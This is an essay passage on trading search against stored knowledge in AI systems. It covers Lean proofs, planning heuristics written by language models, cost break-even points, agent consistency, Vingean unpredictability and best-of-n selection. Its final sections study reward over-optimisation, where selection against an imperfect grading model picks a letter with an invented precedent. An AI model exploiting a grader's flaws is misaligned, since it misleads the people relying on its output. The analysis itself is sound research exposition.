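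Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, it may not support the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead of (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, even though the written argument was still wrong.

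Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches that were more technical between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five. A bound on pressure differs more, and the Lean version uses a different argument to reach it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

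If so, the main theorem is safe, but a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative lemma from the paper has no certificate for it. This gap matters in practice because mathematicians read proofs partly to reuse such pieces. A Lean version also would not necessarily have exposed the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts, because a model could have repaired the sign while translating or proved the result another way.

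Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result is about all possible texts, a specialist can still read nine lines of Lean and agree that they state the intended theorem. But it suggests that no other program could do this last step reliably in every case.

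### Planning with a model of the world

Checkers in planning can be nearly as strict as those in mathematics. A classical planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. People give it a domain model, which lists the available actions, the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The method assumes that nothing relevant is hidden and that the outcome of every action is certain.

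Stacking blocks is the usual teaching example. A robot hand may pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Ten blocks can form about 59 million different sets of stacks, so blind search soon takes a lot of computation. Checking a proposed plan is easy by comparison. The program applies the actions one at a time, checking that each is allowed and that the goal holds at the end. It uses the same few lines of domain model to search for a plan and to check it.

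A reasoning model can propose a plan from a description in plain language, without anyone writing a domain model, but it becomes less reliable as plans get longer. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and one wrong step ruins the plan, a 40-step plan works 67 percent of the time and a 400-step plan only 2 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real models reread and correct their work. Even when a language model does all the planning, a domain model is useful for checking finished plans. With a perfect check, five independent attempts at the 40-step plan would produce at least one correct plan 99.6 percent of the time. The 400-step plan would need about 250 attempts to reach 99 percent.

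If the problem is small enough, a classical planner can also prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable situation. A language model's failure to find a plan in 250 attempts does not prove this. The difference is substantial for a user who needs to know whether a delivery schedule is impossible or just hard to find.

Planners have traditionally needed a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, and a good general-purpose one is hard to design. The best-known is h<sup>FF</sup>, which estimates the distance using a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. In the blocks example, picking up a block would leave the hand both full and still empty. Plans are easy to find in this simplified problem, and their length serves as the estimate. Like the corner table for Rubik's Cube, h<sup>FF</sup> is based on solving an easier problem, though it can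 overestimate the true distance.

Language models can now write such heuristics for a particular domain. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) asked models for several candidate heuristics in Python, tested each on training tasks, and kept the best one. A conventional search then used it on new tasks from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The selected heuristics solved more tasks than h<sup>FF</sup> did in the same planner, Pyperplan, and examined a comparable number of situations. They also beat h<sup>FF</sup> running in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++.

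In SkillsBench, by contrast, models did worse after writing instructions for themselves. One likely reason is that Corrêa and colleagues measured each heuristic before relying on it and threw away the ones that didn't help. And a bad heuristic, like bad move ordering in chess, can slow the search or stop it from finishing in time, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the idea to problems with numerical quantities and others that are awkward to express in the usual planning language. People describe the task in the programming language Rust, and a model writes the heuristic in Rust too. In many cases, this approach matched the leading planners for numerical problems. The model writes the heuristic before the search begins, so the system doesn't have to call the model at every step, and an engineer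 can read and test both the task description and the heuristic.

This arrangement puts each part where its mistakes do the least damage. The language model gives advice, which may be wrong, and the domain model decides what is allowed. The domain model therefore needs the most human attention. In the factory with the drilled base plate, more search would not find the fault, because the faulty schedules would pass every check until someone who had seen the machine added the hole to the model.

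## When is it cheaper to store knowledge than to search again?

A language model wrote each of those planning heuristics once, and the planner could then use it on any number of tasks without calling the model again. Knowledge stored this way costs money to create and maintain, while searching costs money on every query, so which is cheaper depends mainly on how often similar questions come up.

### The break-even point

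Over any period, storing knowledge is cheaper than searching if the number of queries is larger than

(building cost + upkeep) / (search cost per query − lookup cost per query).

A lookup here means any use of stored knowledge, such as applying a rule or running a saved program.

Suppose a company uses an agent to work out which customs forms each parcel needs, at $0.50 a parcel. Writing the rules down would cost $2,000, keeping them up to date would cost $1,000 a year, and applying them would cost $0.01 a parcel. In the first year, the rules pay off after $3,000 / $0.49, or about 6,100 parcels. In later years, the $2,000 is already spent, so the rules are worth maintaining if the company sends more than about 2,000 parcels a year.

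This assumes that the rules cover every parcel. If they cover only 60 percent, and the agent handles the rest, the average saving falls to $0.29 and the first-year break-even rises to about 10,300 parcels. The price of search matters even more. If it fell to $0.05 a parcel, the company would need 75,000 parcels to break even in the first year.

Published break-even figures are often much lower. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes ordinary code for a workflow, and the code then runs without the model. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while using the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the estimated total cost was $555 with the code and $22,000 with the model. Those totals cover inference and infrastructure but not the human work of specifying and revising the workflow,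 which may cost far more than the tokens.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes training a small model to follow a procedure that a large commercial model would otherwise need in its prompt. Generating the training data and fine-tuning the model cost $50 to $80, and the savings covered this within 500 conversations. But the calculation assumes a busy server, because the rented processor costs $2.50 an hour, or about $1,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. A company with only 500 conversations a month would pay $3.60 per conversation for the processor.

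*Agentic Compilation* (2026) gives a simple cost formula for agents that operate websites. An agent that rereads the page at every step repeats all that inference on every run, so its cost is proportional to the number of runs. If a model instead writes a script once, the script can run any number of times without further inference, until a change to the website breaks it. The model then has to write another, so the cost of inference grows with the number of such changes instead of the number of runs.

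### Exchanging training for search

Training also stores knowledge, and researchers have measured how much search it can replace. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search per move, until it was searching only a single position.

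Training uses far more computation than one search, so the tenfold increase in training saves computation overall only after many moves. If the original training took a million times as much computation as searching for one move, the savings would match the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. Jones suggests that training takes so much computation because it has to improve play in every position the program might meet, while a search only has to deal with the one on the board.

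The Hex results also suggest a way to tell when extra computation is helping little. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. It would win at the same rate if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. With *a* draws against *b*, the first player wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player with twice as many draws therefore wins two-thirds of the time, and one with ten times as many wins ten times out of eleven, a gap of 400 Elo points.

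*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 120 per doubling, as a yardstick for language-model agents. An agent that gains less than this would gain more by using the extra compute for independent attempts, if it could always pick the best one. As the chess program Houdini 3 searched more, its gain per doubling fell from well above 120 points to below it, though frequent draws make the later gains look smaller.

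For language models, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared two ways to spend the same computation on mathematics problems. One was to train a model about 14 times larger, and the other was to let the smaller model search for longer. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. The larger model is more expensive at both stages, so with the same total budget the smaller model can multiply its computation per question by

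*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*,

where *M* is the ratio of the models' sizes and *R* is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it trained on. For *M* = 14, the three values of *R* in the study give very different allowances:

| *R* | Computation per question the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times as much |

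Search generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model would be used little. On hard questions or under heavy use, the larger model was usually the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining compute and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one. They sorted the questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which a real system doesn't have, and estimating difficulty without them takes significant computation.

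Later work found larger gains from search. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the mathematics test set MATH-500 when it used the best search strategy. The best strategy depended on the model, the reward model that scored its steps, and the difficulty of the problem. Both of the study's test sets consist of mathematics problems with definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about work that is harder to check.

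Expecting to search also changes how a developer should train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* counts the compute for repeated sampling as part of the training budget and finds that the best choice is a small model trained on far more text than is standard. Each sample then takes less compute because the model is smaller, and the extra text improves its quality. If this is right, heavy use of search is a reason to store more knowledge in each parameter.

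The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would therefore replace only about a threefold increase in inference, compared with fifteenfold in Hex.

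Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and better training algorithms can more than double the slope. The comparison with Hex is also loose, because Ord's estimate covers only the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's initial training.

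### When search keeps getting cheaper

Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months.

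Such a rapid fall in price limits how much it is worth spending to store knowledge. If the price of search falls smoothly by a factor of five a year and demand stays constant, all future searches together will cost 1/ln 5, or about 0.62, times a year of searching at today's price. Storing knowledge would therefore never pay for itself if it cost more than about seven and a half months of searching at today's price, even with free lookups and no upkeep. If the price falls tenfold a year, the limit is about five months.

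I would treat those limits as a warning against long payback periods, not as a forecast. Epoch AI notes that the price decline may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) do especially well on them. It also warns, in a separate analysis, that a shortage of computing capacity could raise the price of the most capable models. Users who always want the newest model may not see their bills fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had dropped quickly, but that much of the progress to higher scores had required more expensive models.

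Larger bills can also mean that models are doing larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. It estimates that, for the longest tasks that frontier models complete in half of their attempts, running the model costs roughly 3 percent of what a person would charge. On that estimate, paying an expert to write rules for an hour costs as much as having a model attempt about 33 hours of expert work, though half of those attempts would fail.

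### Saving the results of a search

A system can save the results of its searches as programs, notes or changes to its weights. AlphaZero improved by training on its search results, and Snell and colleagues proposed doing the same with language models. Distillation can then train a smaller model to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

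*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method that looks for workflows in the action logs of agents that manage computer operations, then turns proven workflows into code in stages. A task takes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents carry it out. A hybrid version, which uses a model only to interpret or classify things at particular steps, takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The final version is ordinary code and uses no tokens.

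A saved program can reduce the work of solving a familiar task without helping on a new one. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested both cases in *Continual-ARC*, using puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the ARC benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out from examples the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

The system saw 25 rules eight times each, always with a new grid. It could ask for demonstrations or submit answers. It lost one point for each demonstration or wrong answer and 16 points for failing a puzzle. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and gave it 100 new grids with the familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They measured how many fewer points it lost than the same system did when they erased its memory before every puzzle.

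These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes and files | −1% | −1% |
| Demonstrations it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the 29 percent in the last column is clearly different from zero. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another, but the rules shared parts. The generators for all 400 training puzzles use one library of 160 basic functions, so an agent could have saved reusable pieces. None of the agents measurably benefited from doing so, even when a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, solved 98 percent of the puzzles and wrote the notes and programs for Qwen.

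Poor notes were only part of the problem on familiar rules. Using the same harness, GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes, selected without information about the next task. The right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 occasions. When instructed to store and reuse one tested program per task, GLM saved 74 percent on familiar rules, but its saving on unfamiliar rules was still too small to distinguish from zero.

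The result for weights also needs qualifying, because part of what Qwen learned was how to use the harness. During training, Qwen played the puzzles and learned to imitate the replies GLM would have given in the same situations. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness. Comparing the later scores with 31 rather than 18 gives a fairer idea of how much it learned about the puzzles.

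The scoring also leaves out the cost of GLM's help and of training, so we can't calculate a break-even point from it. The main experiments are good evidence that these agents didn't turn their notes into general skills. But they used relatively small models on the easiest edition of ARC, so they are weak evidence that stronger agents couldn't.

### Prices on ARC-AGI-1

The same puzzles allow a rough comparison between buying a better model and building a better search procedure. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its reasoning mode off. In a single attempt, it solved 15.5 percent of the puzzles. In their first harness, five copies of the model described possible patterns, then another copy wrote programs and tested them on the examples. The second harness could start new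 copies to look for patterns when a program failed.

The table puts these harnesses beside earlier search systems that Moghe and Chin list and a result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that ARC Prize verified:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving programs with Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | 53.6% | $29 |
| Evolving written instructions with Grok-4 (2025) | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Search with a library of reusable concepts | 77.1% | $2.56 |
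| DeepSeek V3.2, first harness | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, second harness | 67.25% | $0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The two DeepSeek scores come from 400 public puzzles and allow two answers per puzzle. ARC Prize uses a different, unpublished set, so the gap between Gemini and the harnesses is approximate. Moghe and Chin warn that scores on public puzzles may be too high, which would make the true gap larger. Someone who only needed to solve these puzzles would have little reason to build the second harness, since Gemini is cheaper and much more accurate.

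Adding more search to the DeepSeek harness also became expensive. The first harness cost about $0.43 for each puzzle it solved. The second added $0.37 to the cost of every puzzle attempted and raised the share solved by 9.75 percentage points, so each additional solution cost about $3.80. The concept library offers stronger support for storing search results, since it came close to the Grok-4 system's score at less than a third of the cost, but the systems differed in other ways too.

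### Paying for harder problems

Returns diminish much faster on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt, costing at most $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. At this budget, the Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

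Further attempts brought Astra's total to five solutions, but raised the cost to over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. This average understates how quickly the returns fell. A pricing error let Astra spend about $550 per problem in the first run, and it solved a third problem for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of its score. The first run therefore actually cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, while the remaining $180,000 or so produced only two more.

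These later attempts don't give a clean curve, because they used different budgets and set-ups and some repeated problems Astra had already solved, but they do show how much the problems varied. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, and two others in only one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, so it may still be able to solve a few of those 56.

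Requiring Lean proofs adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. Once someone adds such a result, later proofs can cite it instead of deriving it again.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release and came from an unreleased model. This suggests that changing the model may have helped more than running Astra again, though OpenAI has not published the costs needed for a fair comparison.

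### The cost of keeping rules current

Rules about products need updating, unlike a correct proof. R1, an expert system later known as XCON, used such rules to configure orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

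*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day. The system still performed well but was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Wright (1993), writing about a later configuration system at AT&T, cites a similar DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls maintenance the most serious drawback of R1's rules.

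XCON may still have been a good investment. If the $25 million in savings doesn't already allow for upkeep, DEC could have spent about $8,000 on each changed rule before maintenance used it up. A company with fewer orders would have had to maintain the same rules for a much smaller return.

Without updates, the rules would have quickly caused errors. Suppose that half the rules go out of date each year, at a steady rate, and that an order depends on 20 of them. After one month without updates, each rule has a 94 percent chance of still being current, but there is only a 31 percent chance that all 20 are. Real changes do less damage, because some only add new products and don't affect old orders.

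The break-even calculation has to include the cost of errors from outdated rules separately, because an outdated rule costs no more to run than a correct one. In the customs example, the rules save $0.49 a parcel. If a wrong form costs the company $100, that saving disappears once outdated rules cause errors on about one parcel in 200, assuming the agent would have got those parcels right. The agent has this advantage only if it retrieves the current regulations, since what it learned in training may also be out of date.

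Knowledge stored in a model's weights also has to be kept up to date. At $50 to $80 per training run, a company that changed its procedure every week would spend $2,600 to $4,160 a year retraining its small model, not counting testing. Editing the same procedure in a large model's prompt costs almost nothing. The hybrid workflows in *Progressive Crystallization* may be a compromise, since they use code for steps that rarely change and a model for those that need new interpretation each time. For customs forms, the company could write code to fill in the fields and have the agent look up the current tariff for each parcel.

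## Which route makes behaviour easier to predict?

An outdated customs rule produces the same wrong form for every parcel it covers. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that form, but the company using it may have no idea how many of its forms are wrong. People use "predictable" for at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
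- A known failure rate: someone can say in advance how often the system will fail, and on what kind of case.
- Open reasons: a person can inspect why the system gave an answer.
- Excluded actions: there are things the system can't do, whatever the input.

### The same input and the same output

An expert system that applies fixed rules in a fixed order always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts. A chess program that searches to a fixed depth on one processor is equally repeatable, so search alone doesn't make a system random. A time limit can make the program's choices vary, because it may search one move less deeply on a busy computer. Language models are random by design when they draw each token from a range of likely ones.

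A setting called temperature controls how random those draws are. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may change too.

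In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how much agents vary in practice by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

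If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Over five attempts, five successes or none give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents both succeed 60 percent of the time. The first always solves the same 60 percent of the tasks and scores 1. The second solves every task three times out of five and scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and assign people to the rest, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

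Consistency was low for every model, including the newest ones tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased.

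Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks with one harness each, which is a narrow basis for a general claim, and it predates the strongest models of autumn 2026. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that agents become more reliable as their accuracy scores rise. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at a task will succeed five times in a row only 59 percent of the time.

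The same study also contains evidence in favour of extra computation. Models that reasoned before acting were generally more reliable than those that didn't, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They squared the bias so that the two parts add up to the total error, and defined error-incoherence as the variance divided by that total.

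Suppose two models answer four-option multiple-choice questions, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The first is always right on four questions out of five and always picks the same wrong option on the fifth. The second has an 80 percent chance of being right on each question, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If we measure error by squared distance, one of three measures the researchers tried, the first model's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 87 percent.

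A fixed set of rules resembles the first model because all of its errors repeat. Engineers can reproduce and correct such an error, but asking the program again won't help. With the second model, asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all the errors, but engineers couldn't predict from testing which individual answer would be wrong.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model took every test. Across these tests, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned or acted for longer.

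Hard questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. This comparison controls for the question but not for what happened during the attempt, such as an earlier mistake that may have led the model to write more.

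Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So a long chain of reasoning may be a symptom of an attempt going badly, and the study gives little reason to think that a higher effort setting makes a model more erratic.

Combining attempts helped more. The researchers drew 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that more computation can make a system's answers more repeatable. Averaging works best when attempts have no lasting effects. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset it. An agent can't, for example, send a payment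 several times and average the results.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or grew with model size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when errors from bias and variance both fall.

### How often will a set of rules fail?

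Each rule in an expert system is short enough to read and test separately, but rules also affect each other, and XCON's 6,200 rules formed more than 19 million pairs. Suppose one hospital rule halves a drug's dose for patients with weak kidneys, and another halves it for patients over 80. An 85-year-old with weak kidneys gets a quarter of the dose, although the second rule may exist only because kidneys weaken with age. Each rule is sensible when it applies separately, so a reader who studied them one at a time would not find the problem.

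A rule can fail completely and without warning in cases it wasn't written for. The skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a rusty car has no rule that checks whether the patient is a person, or that lowers its confidence when the patient isn't. Rules can also fail without warning when they go out of date. If engineers wrote the tests at the same time as the rules, a change in the regulations makes both wrong, so the tests keep passing.

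An operator can still estimate the failure rate on real cases. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on cases of that kind is below one in a thousand. The same calculation works for a language model. For either system, the estimate stops being valid when the kind of case changes, or when someone edits the rules or updates the model.

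Written rules help people find where a system fails, but they give no special advantage in estimating how often it fails. An engineer can trace an error to a rule and list the other cases that the rule affects. For a language model, the nearest substitute is its own estimate of whether it is right. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for such estimates after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models.

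Calibration alone isn't enough for a user to know which answers to check. A model that is right on 70 percent of tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. The researchers separately measured how well confidence distinguished successes from failures. That measure had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

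### Predicting the result without the moves

People can predict the result of a strong chess program's game much better than its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, explained why in *Vingean uncertainty*. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, but they knew that it chose moves to win, and could be confident that it would usually succeed. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about a mind far more intelligent than his own.

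A thought experiment separates the two kinds of prediction:

1. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you give every legal move a probability of being the one it plays.
2. Someone builds a second player, RandomBlue, that draws its moves at random from your probabilities.
3. Your forecast of the next move is now identical for both players.
4. You still expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You have confidence in Deep Blue because you know its goal and its strength, and a list of probabilities for single moves includes neither.

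Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict a single turn. One commenter objected that this is unremarkable, since the same is true of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

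The thermostat is a good objection to the idea that this kind of prediction needs intelligence. It also makes clear that the target has to be known and the system has to be able to reach it. In a very simple domain, the moves become predictable too. For example, anyone with the table of solutions for the rook ending can look up the moves a perfect program might play.

In a talk in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of AI reasoning, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (The Star, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). According to Republic World (2024), he compared such systems to chess programs whose play the best human players can't predict. The reports also mention a Go move that astonished experts, the 37th in a 2016 game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol.

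The example fits Yudkowsky's account well, because the move was hard to predict but AlphaGo's win in that game was not. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* even states that confidence in the final result grows as the next move becomes harder to guess. Sutskever's remark is plausible as a claim about individual steps, but these examples don't show that reasoning makes results less predictable.

Both games have a target that a computer can check exactly, but a system that drafts legal letters has no such target. If it generates many drafts and submits the one that a grading model scores highest, we can safely predict that the letter will have a high score. Whether the letter will be good depends on the errors in the scoring.

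### Searching for the highest score

Suppose one draft letter in a thousand contains an invented precedent persuasive enough to get the top score from the grading model. With ten drafts, the system picks such a letter about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 drafts it picks one 63 percent of the time, and with 5,000, more than 99 percent. A pass-or-fail checker with a fixed error rate lets through the same mixture of right and wrong answers however many answers it checks. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is more dangerous because a larger search is more likely to include one that exploits the grading model's worst flaw.

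Random errors in the score have a milder effect. If they vary as much as the quality of the drafts, and both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring draft is still better than average, but only by about half as much as its score indicates.

There is a limit to how much damage this kind of selection can do. The system can't choose a draft unless it has generated it, so picking the best of *n* can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely. Researchers often use a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For the best of *n* samples, it is

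log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

using natural logarithms. A proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) comes down to these steps:

1. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank *u* of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
2. The best of *n* answers ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. Selection therefore makes an answer of rank *u* more likely by a factor of *n* × *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>.
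3. The logarithm of this factor is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*.
4. Among selected answers, the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. Putting this into step 3 gives the formula.

The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 for the best of ten to 3.6 for the best of a hundred and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller than the formula gives, though researchers have often quoted the formula as exact. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time. Even if the system always selects the better one, that answer only becomes twice as likely, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples and keeps rising with more samples. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore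 treats the formula as an upper bound.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how quality changes as the divergence grows. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, while the system optimised its answers for the score from a second reward model, an imperfect proxy. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the curve for the best of *n* has the form

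gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

where *α* describes the initial gain and *β* the damage from over-optimisation. To take convenient numbers, let *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 samples. With 10,000 samples it has lost about a fifth of its peak value, at nearly seventy times the cost.

Reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy gave a similar pattern, but it took more divergence to improve the answers and more to make them worse. Adding a penalty for divergence, a common precaution, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score.

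These curves made accurate predictions, so even over-optimisation can be forecast. But the researchers had a gold score to measure. A law firm with a perfect measure of a good letter would use it to choose its letters instead of the proxy.

A recent theoretical paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), relates the safe amount of optimisation to the data behind the score. It considers a proxy trained on comparisons between answers. The gap between proxy and true reward is at most about

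*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, log(*pM*))),

where *K* is the allowed divergence, *pM* is roughly the effective number of comparisons for a prompt, and *σ* is a constant. The paper recommends letting *K* grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since the divergence for the best of *n* is at most about log *n* − 1, this suggests that the number of samples should grow roughly in line with the number of comparisons. The result is for large values of both, so it gives an order of magnitude and not a setting to copy.

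### One model, three time horizons

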